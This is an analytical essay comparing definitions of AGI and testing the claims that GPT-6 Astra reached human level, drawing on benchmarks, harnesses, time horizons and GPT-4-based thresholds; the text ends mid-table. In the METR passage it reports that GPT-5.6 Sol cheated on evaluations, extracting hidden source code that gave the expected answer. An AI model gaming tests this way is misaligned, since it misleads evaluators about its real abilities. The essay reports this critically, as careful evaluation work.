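The same question can also test different abilities in people and machines. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common IQ test, asks people to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text than as images. In another case, an engineer enlarged some visual puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse. These failures appear to come more from poor vision than from poor reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by scoring the text and image versions of Raven's separately, at two points each.

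Workarounds for missing abilities make the results harder to interpret. A model can appear to have long-term memory if its developers feed old conversations back into it, and to know more facts if it can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and turn off search when they test knowledge and memory. They argue that feeding in old material takes too much computing and becomes too unreliable over days or weeks of work.

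Burnell and colleagues would instead measure memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of how it does so. A harness that saves notes and retrieves them in later sessions might therefore earn credit. They also caution that a system that looks up historical events online demonstrates search, not memory. Someone choosing an assistant mainly needs to know whether it remembers, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model itself can learn needs the stricter test. The definition therefore has to specify whether it measures the whole system's memory or the model's own ability to learn.

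### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues' profile also has ten parts, but only some match the CHC list. Each part compares a system with a sample of people on one faculty. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine the basic ones.

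Hendrycks and colleagues score seeing and hearing as separate abilities, while DeepMind treats both as parts of perception. A system that can't hear would therefore lose all the credit for one ability under the first scheme, but only part of the credit for one faculty under the second. Burnell and colleagues also say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed for every faculty, but don't treat it as a faculty itself because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed in their definition, and removing it would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 60 percent.

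The DeepMind framework doesn't require choosing weights for a total score, and its percentiles would show directly how a system compares with people. But it is much further from producing results. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three imaginary systems and don't profile a real one. They also haven't shown how a weakness in each faculty affects work outside the laboratory. They have good reasons to think, for example, that a system that can't plan will fail at long projects, but they say researchers still need to test such links.

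### AGI as an artificial scientist

Both frameworks assume that a general system should have roughly the same abilities as a person. Burnell and colleagues think some human abilities probably won't matter for AI, and that AI will develop others that people lack. Some systems can already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but a profile based on people doesn't count such abilities.

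In 2025, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett proposed a definition that drops the educated adult as the standard. Bennett treats intelligence as the ability to adapt and defines AGI as an artificial scientist, judged by how well it can investigate something unfamiliar. Bennett considers the amounts of data and energy that current systems need to be the main obstacles.

Under Bennett's definition, a system that discovered a new law of chemistry from a few experiments would be a strong candidate for AGI even if it couldn't keep a beat or recognize a popular song. Needing millions of examples to learn anything new would make a system a weak candidate, even if its exam results were excellent. The AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture would count in favor of the system that produced it, but one proof in mathematics is little evidence that the same system could plan and interpret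 experiments in biology.

Bennett's definition is a better fit for anyone mainly interested in whether AI can speed up research. It is harder to turn into a threshold, because science has no agreed list of problems that a general scientist must solve, and a discovery can't be used as a test once its solution is public. Testers could invent environments with hidden rules and measure how much data and energy a system needs to work them out. They would still have to decide how efficient a system must be, and the most obvious reference point is a human scientist given the same problem.

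## Did GPT-6 Astra reach human level?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. By September 6, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive had linked it to the arrival of AGI. Astra is a hard case for human-level definitions because it beat ordinary people on a test designed to show what AI lacks, but scored much lower on tests closer to office work.

### What Brockman and Huang said

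OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left readers to decide whether the model qualified but added, "I think we're there", as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports. He was more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold", but didn't say where that threshold was.

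Other OpenAI executives gave different answers. About a week before the briefing, Sam Altman told TIME that OpenAI was not quite at AGI, according to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). He expected OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. At about the same time, chief research officer Mark Chen estimated that the company was 80 percent of the way there. The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results at the launch but did not use the term AGI.

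Nvidia's Jensen Huang was blunter, posting on September 6, "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team" (PYMNTS, *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he also credited the 100,000 Nvidia chips used in training, after deleting a post that said 300,000. Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), so by his own account Astra was not the first system to reach it.

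Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester accepts that AGI has arrived, but it agreed that Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement.

Other researchers objected to the substance of the claim. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would count against Astra under Shane Legg's early description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't believe Astra is AGI, since she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it against. Her argument is a good reason to withhold a verdict, but it doesn't support either answer.

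The researchers who had worked on AGI longest disagreed about what was missing. Ben Goertzel, who had used Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point doesn't count against a human-level claim, which only requires matching a capable person. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues instead that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because mastering language lets a system attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even if it does some of them badly.

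### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

The strongest evidence that Astra reached human level comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games with no instructions. The player must explore each game to work out its rules and goal, then plan a way to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It measures efficiency by counting the actions a player takes, because a player who learns the rules quickly wastes fewer moves.

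ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for puzzle skill. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

Leaving out people who didn't finish makes the baseline harder to beat. If only 60 percent of players completed a level, the median finisher would be at the 70th percentile of everyone who tried. But a system that was always slightly better than the median would beat it on every level and still rank close to the middle of the group, so the 96 percent figure is not a percentile. The average saving of 51.7 percent suggests a much larger lead, but converting it into a percentile would require knowing how much people's action counts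 varied.

The testers found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised them, because before the launch of ARC-AGI-3 they had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, even once AI could finish the games. Astra tracked its games in a compact notation it invented as it played, recording positions, rules and planned moves.

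Astra compares less favorably with people when efficiency is measured in money instead of actions. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817. Human participants earned $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or about $18 per completed game. At that rate, the cost of Astra's run would have paid for more than 1,000 completed games. ARC Prize's definition doesn't specify whether "as efficiently" refers to actions, money or energy, and for now Astra has a clear advantage only in actions.

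ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability but does not claim that it is AGI. When the foundation launched the benchmark, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and predictable results, which much of life lacks. A player who can learn a maze with moving guards in an afternoon may not be able to learn to manage a building site.

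### Did the model pass, or the system around it?

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The "provider adapter" also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
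| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting with the adapter, but its score varied by 45 points in the standard harness. Its performance therefore seems to have depended more on what it could carry from one move to the next than on how much it reasoned about each move. The comparison with people on 96 percent of levels comes from the adapter runs, so it doesn't show that Astra would match people in the standard harness.

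About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had argued for letting models keep their reasoning. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense old context. The Decoder reports that OpenAI argued a benchmark always measures the setup as well as the model, and that ARC Prize replied that a shared setup keeps the comparison between companies fair.

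Both arguments are right, because they concern different comparisons. Models should be ranked on results from the same harness. OpenAI's launch table instead lists 99.9 percent for Astra beside 7.8 percent for Sol, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap partly to the change of harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

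The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people. The human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier and didn't have to rely on written notes. The adapter's two settings are also general features, not aids to these particular games. ARC Prize takes the stricter view that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too.

A third harness went further than the other two by letting Astra write and run its own code. For one maze game, Astra built separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the guards' patrols. The human participants had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

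### Lower scores without a human baseline

Astra scored much lower on several other tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement.

| Benchmark | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best listed Claude model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |

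OpenAI gives no human score for any of the three benchmarks, so Astra's 41.4 percent on AutomationBench doesn't prove that it is below human level. Astra would match office workers if they averaged 40 percent, but would be far behind if they averaged 95 percent. Its 72.6 percent on OSWorld is even harder to interpret because it covers only the tasks that work without internet access and includes partial credit. Astra may have fully completed fewer than 72.6 percent of those tasks.

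The scores do show that Astra had close competitors. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives it 61 on an intelligence index, tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's index put Astra first overall, at 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its general ability therefore needs a reason to exclude Fable 5.1, which came out two days earlier without any such announcement from Brockman or Huang.

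There is little evidence on how well Astra does paid work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks. On Epoch AI's small test of its own staff's work, Astra earned about two-thirds of the marks. However, Huxiu reports that Ethan Mollick, who had early access, found Astra could work for days on one complex job, such as building a walk-through Library of Alexandria, which required programming, historical research and design. Huxiu cautions that nearly all such examples come from people with early access or business ties to OpenAI.

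### How required reliability changes the result

The evaluation group METR avoids the missing-baseline problem by first timing people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The time they take becomes each task's length. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

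If h is the 50 percent horizon and t is the time a task takes a person, the curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A larger β means the success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, the forum user tdko reported METR's time horizons for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Those figures give β ≈ 0.81, which can be used to estimate the horizon at higher success rates.

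| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes (calculated) |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (calculated) |

The last two rows assume that the curve keeps its shape at high success rates, which is hard to check. But the same model could pass or fail a "two-hour task" threshold depending only on whether the definition requires a 50 or 80 percent success rate. A 50 percent rate may be enough when someone can easily check the result and try again, but it is not enough for filing a tax return.

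Huxiu's discussion of GPT-6 gives time horizons of 12 hours at 50 percent success and 70 minutes at 80 percent, but these figures probably belong to an older model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra reports the same 12-hour figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about seven months before Astra.

Even for Opus 4.6, the estimate had a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than eight. The test has few very long tasks, and METR often had to estimate how long those would take a person. The best models already solve most of the shorter ones. METR would need longer tasks to give a precise figure for a stronger model such as Astra.

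Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a job should count them as failures, because finding a test's hidden answer doesn't give an employer working software.

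METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on work that a computer can check but did worse on tasks that need judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When they designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Most people couldn't design a useful AI evaluation either, so the result on philosophical arguments is better evidence of a gap between AI and people.

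Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation or from differences in how the companies measure success. Still, a gap that large makes it risky to treat a time horizon as the length of an ordinary assignment someone could give an AI.

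### The AGI Society's comparison with older tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, a research organization, assessed the model against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by noting that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or standard of evidence, and adds that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

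The AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. Those results make it reasonable to expect Astra to pass, but they don't show that Astra itself has. OpenAI trained Astra for work on a computer, and a model can improve at that without getting better at passing for a person in conversation.

The evidence on the Lovelace Test also predates GPT-6 Astra. The test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. This made more sense for hand-written programs, because the developers of a large neural network can rarely trace exactly why it produced a particular sentence. Even a dull or mistaken answer might therefore qualify, so a useful version would also have to require the creation to be good.

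Several of the other proposed tests require a robot body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The Piaget-MacGyver Room requires a system to solve problems with whatever ordinary objects are in the room. Astra could attempt either test only if someone connected it to a robot, and it might then fail because the robot's hands were inadequate. Someone who defines AGI by cognitive ability could reasonably skip both tests. Without them, it would be harder to show that Astra meets Gubrud's original definition, which included essentially any industrial or military work.

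The Robot Student Test requires a machine to enroll at a university and earn a degree. Passing exams is now the easy part, while attending classes and working with other students for several years would test memory and social skills that short benchmarks miss. However, the model would be obsolete long before the result arrived. Nilsson's Employment Test measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do, and it has the same problems as OpenAI's charter with choosing and weighting jobs.

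The AGI Society also lists research on Atari games, household robots, self-driving cars and automated laboratories. Different systems produced most of these results, so together they describe the state of AI as a whole rather than Astra's abilities. For example, within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. Even if the proof holds, only formalizing and verifying it would count as Astra's work. Outside experts had not yet examined the proof when the AGI Society wrote.

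### The verdict under each definition

If a definition requires success at every task or in every occupation, one clear failure is enough to show that a model doesn't meet it. Epoch AI's small test of its own staff's work is therefore enough for a provisional "not met" under the two strictest work-based definitions, although it couldn't have shown that the model met them.

Whether Astra reached human level under *A Definition of AGI* could depend on its memory. *A Definition of AGI* gives no credit for long-term memory that depends on workarounds. Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work in OpenAI's coding software. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that whether a system remembers through its trained weights or through a scratchpad is a detail. A tester who followed the paper would disagree and might give Astra a zero for memory storage, the same score GPT-5 received.

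| Definition or test | Verdict for Astra | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended ability through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Met | Earlier language models already met it |
| Median human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 | Met with the adapter | Fewer actions on 96% of levels; it scored only 62.7% in the standard harness |
| Any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Not tested | The games cover one narrow kind of learning |
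| Turing test | Not tested | The evidence comes from GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 |
| Weak AGI question on Metaculus | Not tested | No demonstration of all four abilities in one system |
| Barnett's AGI question on Metaculus | Not tested | No robot assembly or two-hour Turing test |
| "Competent" AGI (Levels of AGI) | Not tested | No agreed set of tasks |
| Ten-faculty profile (DeepMind) | Not tested | Needs results from a representative sample of adults on the same tasks |
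| 100% on *A Definition of AGI* | Not tested | Published totals cover GPT-4 and GPT-5; memory storage is the likeliest failure |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not tested | No broad comparison with workers |
| Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | Not met | Fell short on Epoch AI's tasks |
| Every mainly non-physical occupation (LEAP) | Not met, on limited evidence | Fell short on research work at Epoch AI |
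| Eight of ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not tested | No attempt at the full list |
| Artificial scientist (Bennett) | Not tested | No measure of how efficiently it investigates unfamiliar problems |

Later models have not changed any of these verdicts. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent, all released by mid-November. The list doesn't specify the harness, but Astra's listed score is 99.95 percent, so it probably uses adapter results where they exist. Three companies now have models near the maximum score, so the benchmark can do little to distinguish them. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 also fell short on Epoch AI's staff tasks.

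## What happens when the bar is a named model?

Many of the verdicts on Astra are "not tested" because nobody has measured people on the same tasks. A named-model threshold avoids this problem by comparing Astra with another model, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Campaigners, the White House, forecasters and AI companies have all set such thresholds, and their wordings cover surprisingly different sets of models.

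### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a Future of Life Institute open letter dated March 22, 2023, called on all AI labs to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. By early May it had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of researchers and executives. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly.

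Verification requires something an inspector can check. Critics soon complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power. A pause could therefore apply to training runs above some threshold, but the institute didn't propose a number.

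The same FAQ described the call as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". *Policymaking In The Pause*, a Future of Life Institute policy brief, referred instead to experiments that scale up the size and general capabilities of the most powerful systems to date. These wordings cover different models. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size, measured in parameters (its adjustable numbers), multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. A model with half as many parameters as GPT-4 and four times as much text would be smaller but would need twice the compute and would probably be more capable. A pause on "larger" models would allow it, but a pause on models trained with more compute than GPT-4 would not.

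A ban on training needs a threshold based on something like compute, because nobody can test a model before it is trained, but a lab can estimate a run's compute in advance. But OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders had to guess. Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023) equates 2.1 × 10^24 operations with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute, which puts GPT-4 at roughly 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

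PauseAI (2024), a campaign group that wants a global treaty, did supply numbers. Its October 2024 proposal counts a model as "more powerful than GPT-4" if it meets any one of three conditions:

- more than 10^12 parameters;
- more than 10^25 operations of training compute;
- capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4's.

If the Metaculus estimate is right, GPT-4 used about twice the compute limit. A lab that repeated OpenAI's training run exactly would count as building something "more powerful than GPT-4". A safety margin like that is reasonable in a ban, but it makes the threshold's name misleading.

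PauseAI explains in *Mitigating pause failures* that it added the capabilities condition because better training data, algorithms or ways of running a model can make smaller models dangerous too. The condition covers dangerous models that the compute limit misses, but it also brings back the original complaint that someone has to predict whether an unfinished model will exceed GPT-4, and at which tasks.

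### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight commitments, including promises to test major public releases for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and publish safety reports. A scope clause limits these three and two others to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2.

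Most of the names on that list don't affect the threshold, because a language model has to beat the best of them to be ahead of the frontier. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank, identified GPT-4 as the best general-purpose system of the day, so adding Titan and PaLM 2 changes nothing. DALL-E 2 does matter, because it sets a separate threshold for image generators.

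The word "current" is harder to interpret. It could mean July 2023, which would fix the threshold for language models at GPT-4 permanently, or the day a company releases its next model, in which case the threshold would rise as the industry's models improve. The second reading seems more likely, since the clause names models only as examples and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation replaced them.

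A second version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, from September 2023, names no models. Its scope clause covers models that are overall more powerful than the most advanced model the same company has produced.

Suppose that a model's power could be measured on a single scale, with GPT-4 at 100 and a rival company's best model at 80, and that OpenAI later releases a model at 120. The table shows which releases each wording would cover.

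| Release | Above GPT-4 (pause letter; July commitments if "current" means July 2023) | Above the industry's best (July commitments if "current" means the release date) | Above the company's own best (September commitments) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI releases its model at 120 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rival equals GPT-4 while GPT-4 still leads | No | No | Yes |
| The rival reaches 110 after OpenAI has reached 120 | Yes | No | Yes |
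| The rival improves from 80 to 85 | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI adds a cheaper model at 110 after the one at 120 | Yes | No | No |

(The pause letter concerned training and the commitments mostly concern public releases, so the table compares only where they set the threshold.)

Fist warned that the July commitments didn't apply to systems no more capable than GPT-4. If the threshold moves with the industry, a company could stay just behind the leader for years without releasing a model that the commitments cover.

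The case for leaving out such models is that the public already has a system with the same abilities, and that testers learn most from a model that can do things no earlier one could. But this depends on the rival's safeguards being as good as the leader's. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, pointed out that an uncensored version of one of Meta's Llama 2 models appeared online a day after Meta released them. Llama 2 was no stronger than GPT-4, so the July commitments wouldn't have covered a release like it.

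The September wording covers the rival that equals GPT-4. It is also easier for a company to apply, because the company can run both models. But it compares a new model with the best one the company has "produced", including any it hasn't released. A company that keeps a powerful model for internal use could therefore release a weaker version without the promised tests, even if that version were stronger than anything else on the market. Companies do keep such models, as OpenAI did with the one behind its proposed Navier–Stokes proof.

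The September clause also has no separate threshold for images. If a company makes both chatbots and image generators, its new image generator would have to be "overall more powerful" than its best chatbot, and it's hard to say what that would mean.

### How forecasting questions settled

Forecasting questions have to end in an answer, so they are a good test of whether a named-model threshold is usable. Eight such questions ended as follows.

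| Question | Platform | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When will a model replace GPT-4 at the top of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard? | Metaculus | March 26, 2024 |
| When will a Chinese lab train a model with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute? | Metaculus | May 28, 2024 |
| Will a model at least as capable as "original GPT-4" be widely available for download before 2025? | Metaculus | Yes |
| Will an open-source model have GPT-4's capabilities before 2027? | Metaculus | Yes |
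| When will a Chinese model surpass GPT-4's few-shot score on MMLU? | Metaculus | Annulled |
| Will an open-source model beat GPT-4 in 2024? | Manifold | N/A |
| Will a rival strongly surpass OpenAI's models before the end of 2024? | Manifold | No |
| Will a rival strongly surpass OpenAI's models at the end of 2025? | Manifold | Yes |

Six of the eight produced an answer, an advantage over the weak AGI question on Metaculus, which still had none in 2026.

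The clearest questions relied on a public source to compare models. The first question in the table, by NMorrison (2023), used Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The forecasters' median date for that question was only 24 days later than the actual date. For the question about Chinese training compute, the median was 36 days late.

It can be unclear what counts as GPT-4, even on a public leaderboard. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update from the group that runs the leaderboard, users had wondered since the model's June update whether its performance had changed. LMSYS had been combining votes for the March and June versions, and it now separated them. If a newer version had overtaken an older one at the top, one reader could have said that a new model had replaced GPT-4 and another that GPT-4 was still first.

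Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) specifies the "original GPT-4", which makes clear which version is meant. Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* doesn't specify a version. It was to resolve as YES if an open model came within one percentage point of GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers. One trader thought a model called Nemotron already qualified, assuming the question meant the original GPT-4. Another asked whether GPT-4o counted, and a third asked, "Which GPT-4?"

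Naming the exact model version doesn't make a question resolvable if the comparison is vague. Manifold's market *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* specified the November 2023 version of GPT-4 but required a better score on "X" major benchmarks, with X to be specified later. The creator never added a number to the description and appeared to stop answering questions. Traders also disagreed about whether Meta's Llama models were open source, because Meta had published the weights but not everything used to make the models. Manifold settled the market as N/A.

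A single benchmark score is a more precise bar but can also fail. *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance* (Lawrence, 2023) uses GPT-4's score on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark that Barnett's AGI question also uses. "Few-shot" means that the model sees a few solved examples first. Metaculus annulled Lawrence's question in September 2025. Such questions depend on developers testing their models the same way, because scores obtained with different prompts aren't directly comparable.

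Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* sets a more flexible bar. Its description calls "better" a moving target because researchers keep changing their minds about which benchmarks work. It requires matching or better results on at least three fairly general benchmarks that are standard at the time. This rule adapts well to new benchmarks, but a model could satisfy it by winning on three and still lose on ten others.

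The two markets on surpassing OpenAI compared rivals with the company's whole range of models, including future ones. In the 2024 edition of Manifold's *Will there be an AI language model that strongly surpasses ChatGPT*, the creator called popularity "arguably most important" and planned to use it to decide close cases. Google and OpenAI ended the year tied on Chatbot Arena, and the market resolved as NO because OpenAI had the larger audience.

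For the 2025 edition on Manifold, the creator published many clarifications in November and December, while Google's Gemini 3 was ahead and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.2. In them, the creator wrote that no specific metric defined "strongly surpassed" and that they would grade OpenAI more harshly because it had the most recent release. The market resolved YES after GPT-5.2 ranked below its rivals. This was reasonable, but a trader could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still lost by misjudging how the creator would interpret them.

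### Does surpassing GPT-4 make a system general?

A model can surpass GPT-4 without being AGI, but some texts use a GPT-4-level threshold to define "general" AI. PauseAI's 2024 proposal would have restricted "general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The PauseAI (2025) version restricts "general AI systems", which it defines by the same limits on parameters and compute or by an expected MMLU score above 86 percent.

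PauseAI's definition no longer names GPT-4 but still uses its score. *AI forecasting two years in* gives GPT-4's MMLU score as 86.4 percent, the highest of any system as of June 30, 2023. GPT-4 therefore counts as general under PauseAI's definition.

The definition includes some narrow systems. A huge video generator could qualify because of its training compute, even if it couldn't answer a simple question. PauseAI says it isn't targeting narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, but its parameter and compute limits don't measure breadth. MMLU does cover many subjects, but only through multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 did well on it, yet *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4 a score of only 27 percent.

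The definition could also exclude a system that many people would call general. Few people could score 86 percent across subjects from law to physics, so a modest-sized AI with all the abilities of an ordinary person might not qualify. These problems matter little in a treaty proposal, where "general" only marks the models that need permission, but they would matter if someone quoted the definition as evidence that AGI had arrived.

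In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, their commentary on the White House commitments, Ee and O'Brien similarly describe the July scope clause as defining frontier models, which they call general-purpose models. But the clause refers to "generative" models, a category that includes DALL-E 2, which only makes images. A better image generator could be ahead of the frontier in image generation without being general-purpose.

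If a model surpasses GPT-4, we can conclude that it is general when two conditions hold. The new model must do at least as well as GPT-4 on every task, so that it has at least the same breadth, and GPT-4 must itself count as general. Someone who agrees with Agüera y Arcas that AGI arrived with the first large language models can accept the second condition, but most of the stricter definitions don't count GPT-4 as general.

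The first condition is also hard to meet, because a model can be better "overall" but worse at some tasks. If GPT-4 gained one point in mathematics and nothing else changed, the improved model would be better than GPT-4 but would score 28 percent on the scale in *A Definition of AGI*, 72 points short of AGI.

Named models can still help people apply a human-level threshold. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* requires a score above 95 percent on the same scale used to evaluate GPT-4 and GPT-5. If someone other than the original evaluators grades a new system, the grading must be credibly comparable with the original evaluations. The new grader can check this by scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5 first and seeing whether the totals match.

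### Why a fixed threshold ages

OpenAI now ties one of its safety rules to a named model. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its AI agents. If a model is at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

The words "at least as capable" avoid the gap that Fist found, because they include a model that only equals Astra. OpenAI can also run Astra for as long as it wants, so it won't lose its point of comparison. Deciding when to compare the models is harder, because a new model may begin a reinforcement learning run below Astra's level and overtake it partway through. OpenAI therefore has to monitor such runs from the start or keep testing the model as it learns. Outsiders can't check the comparison if they have no access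 to the new model.

People outside a company also depend on it to keep the old model available, and OpenAI has already withdrawn GPT-4.5. A withdrawn model's old benchmark scores remain, but nobody can test it on benchmarks created later. A downloadable model is a safer bar because anyone can keep a copy, though the strongest models often aren't downloadable.

Even if the old model remains available, matching it soon becomes cheap. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a level of performance that costs C today will cost C / 13^t after t years.

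| Years later | Cost of work that now costs $1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | $77 |
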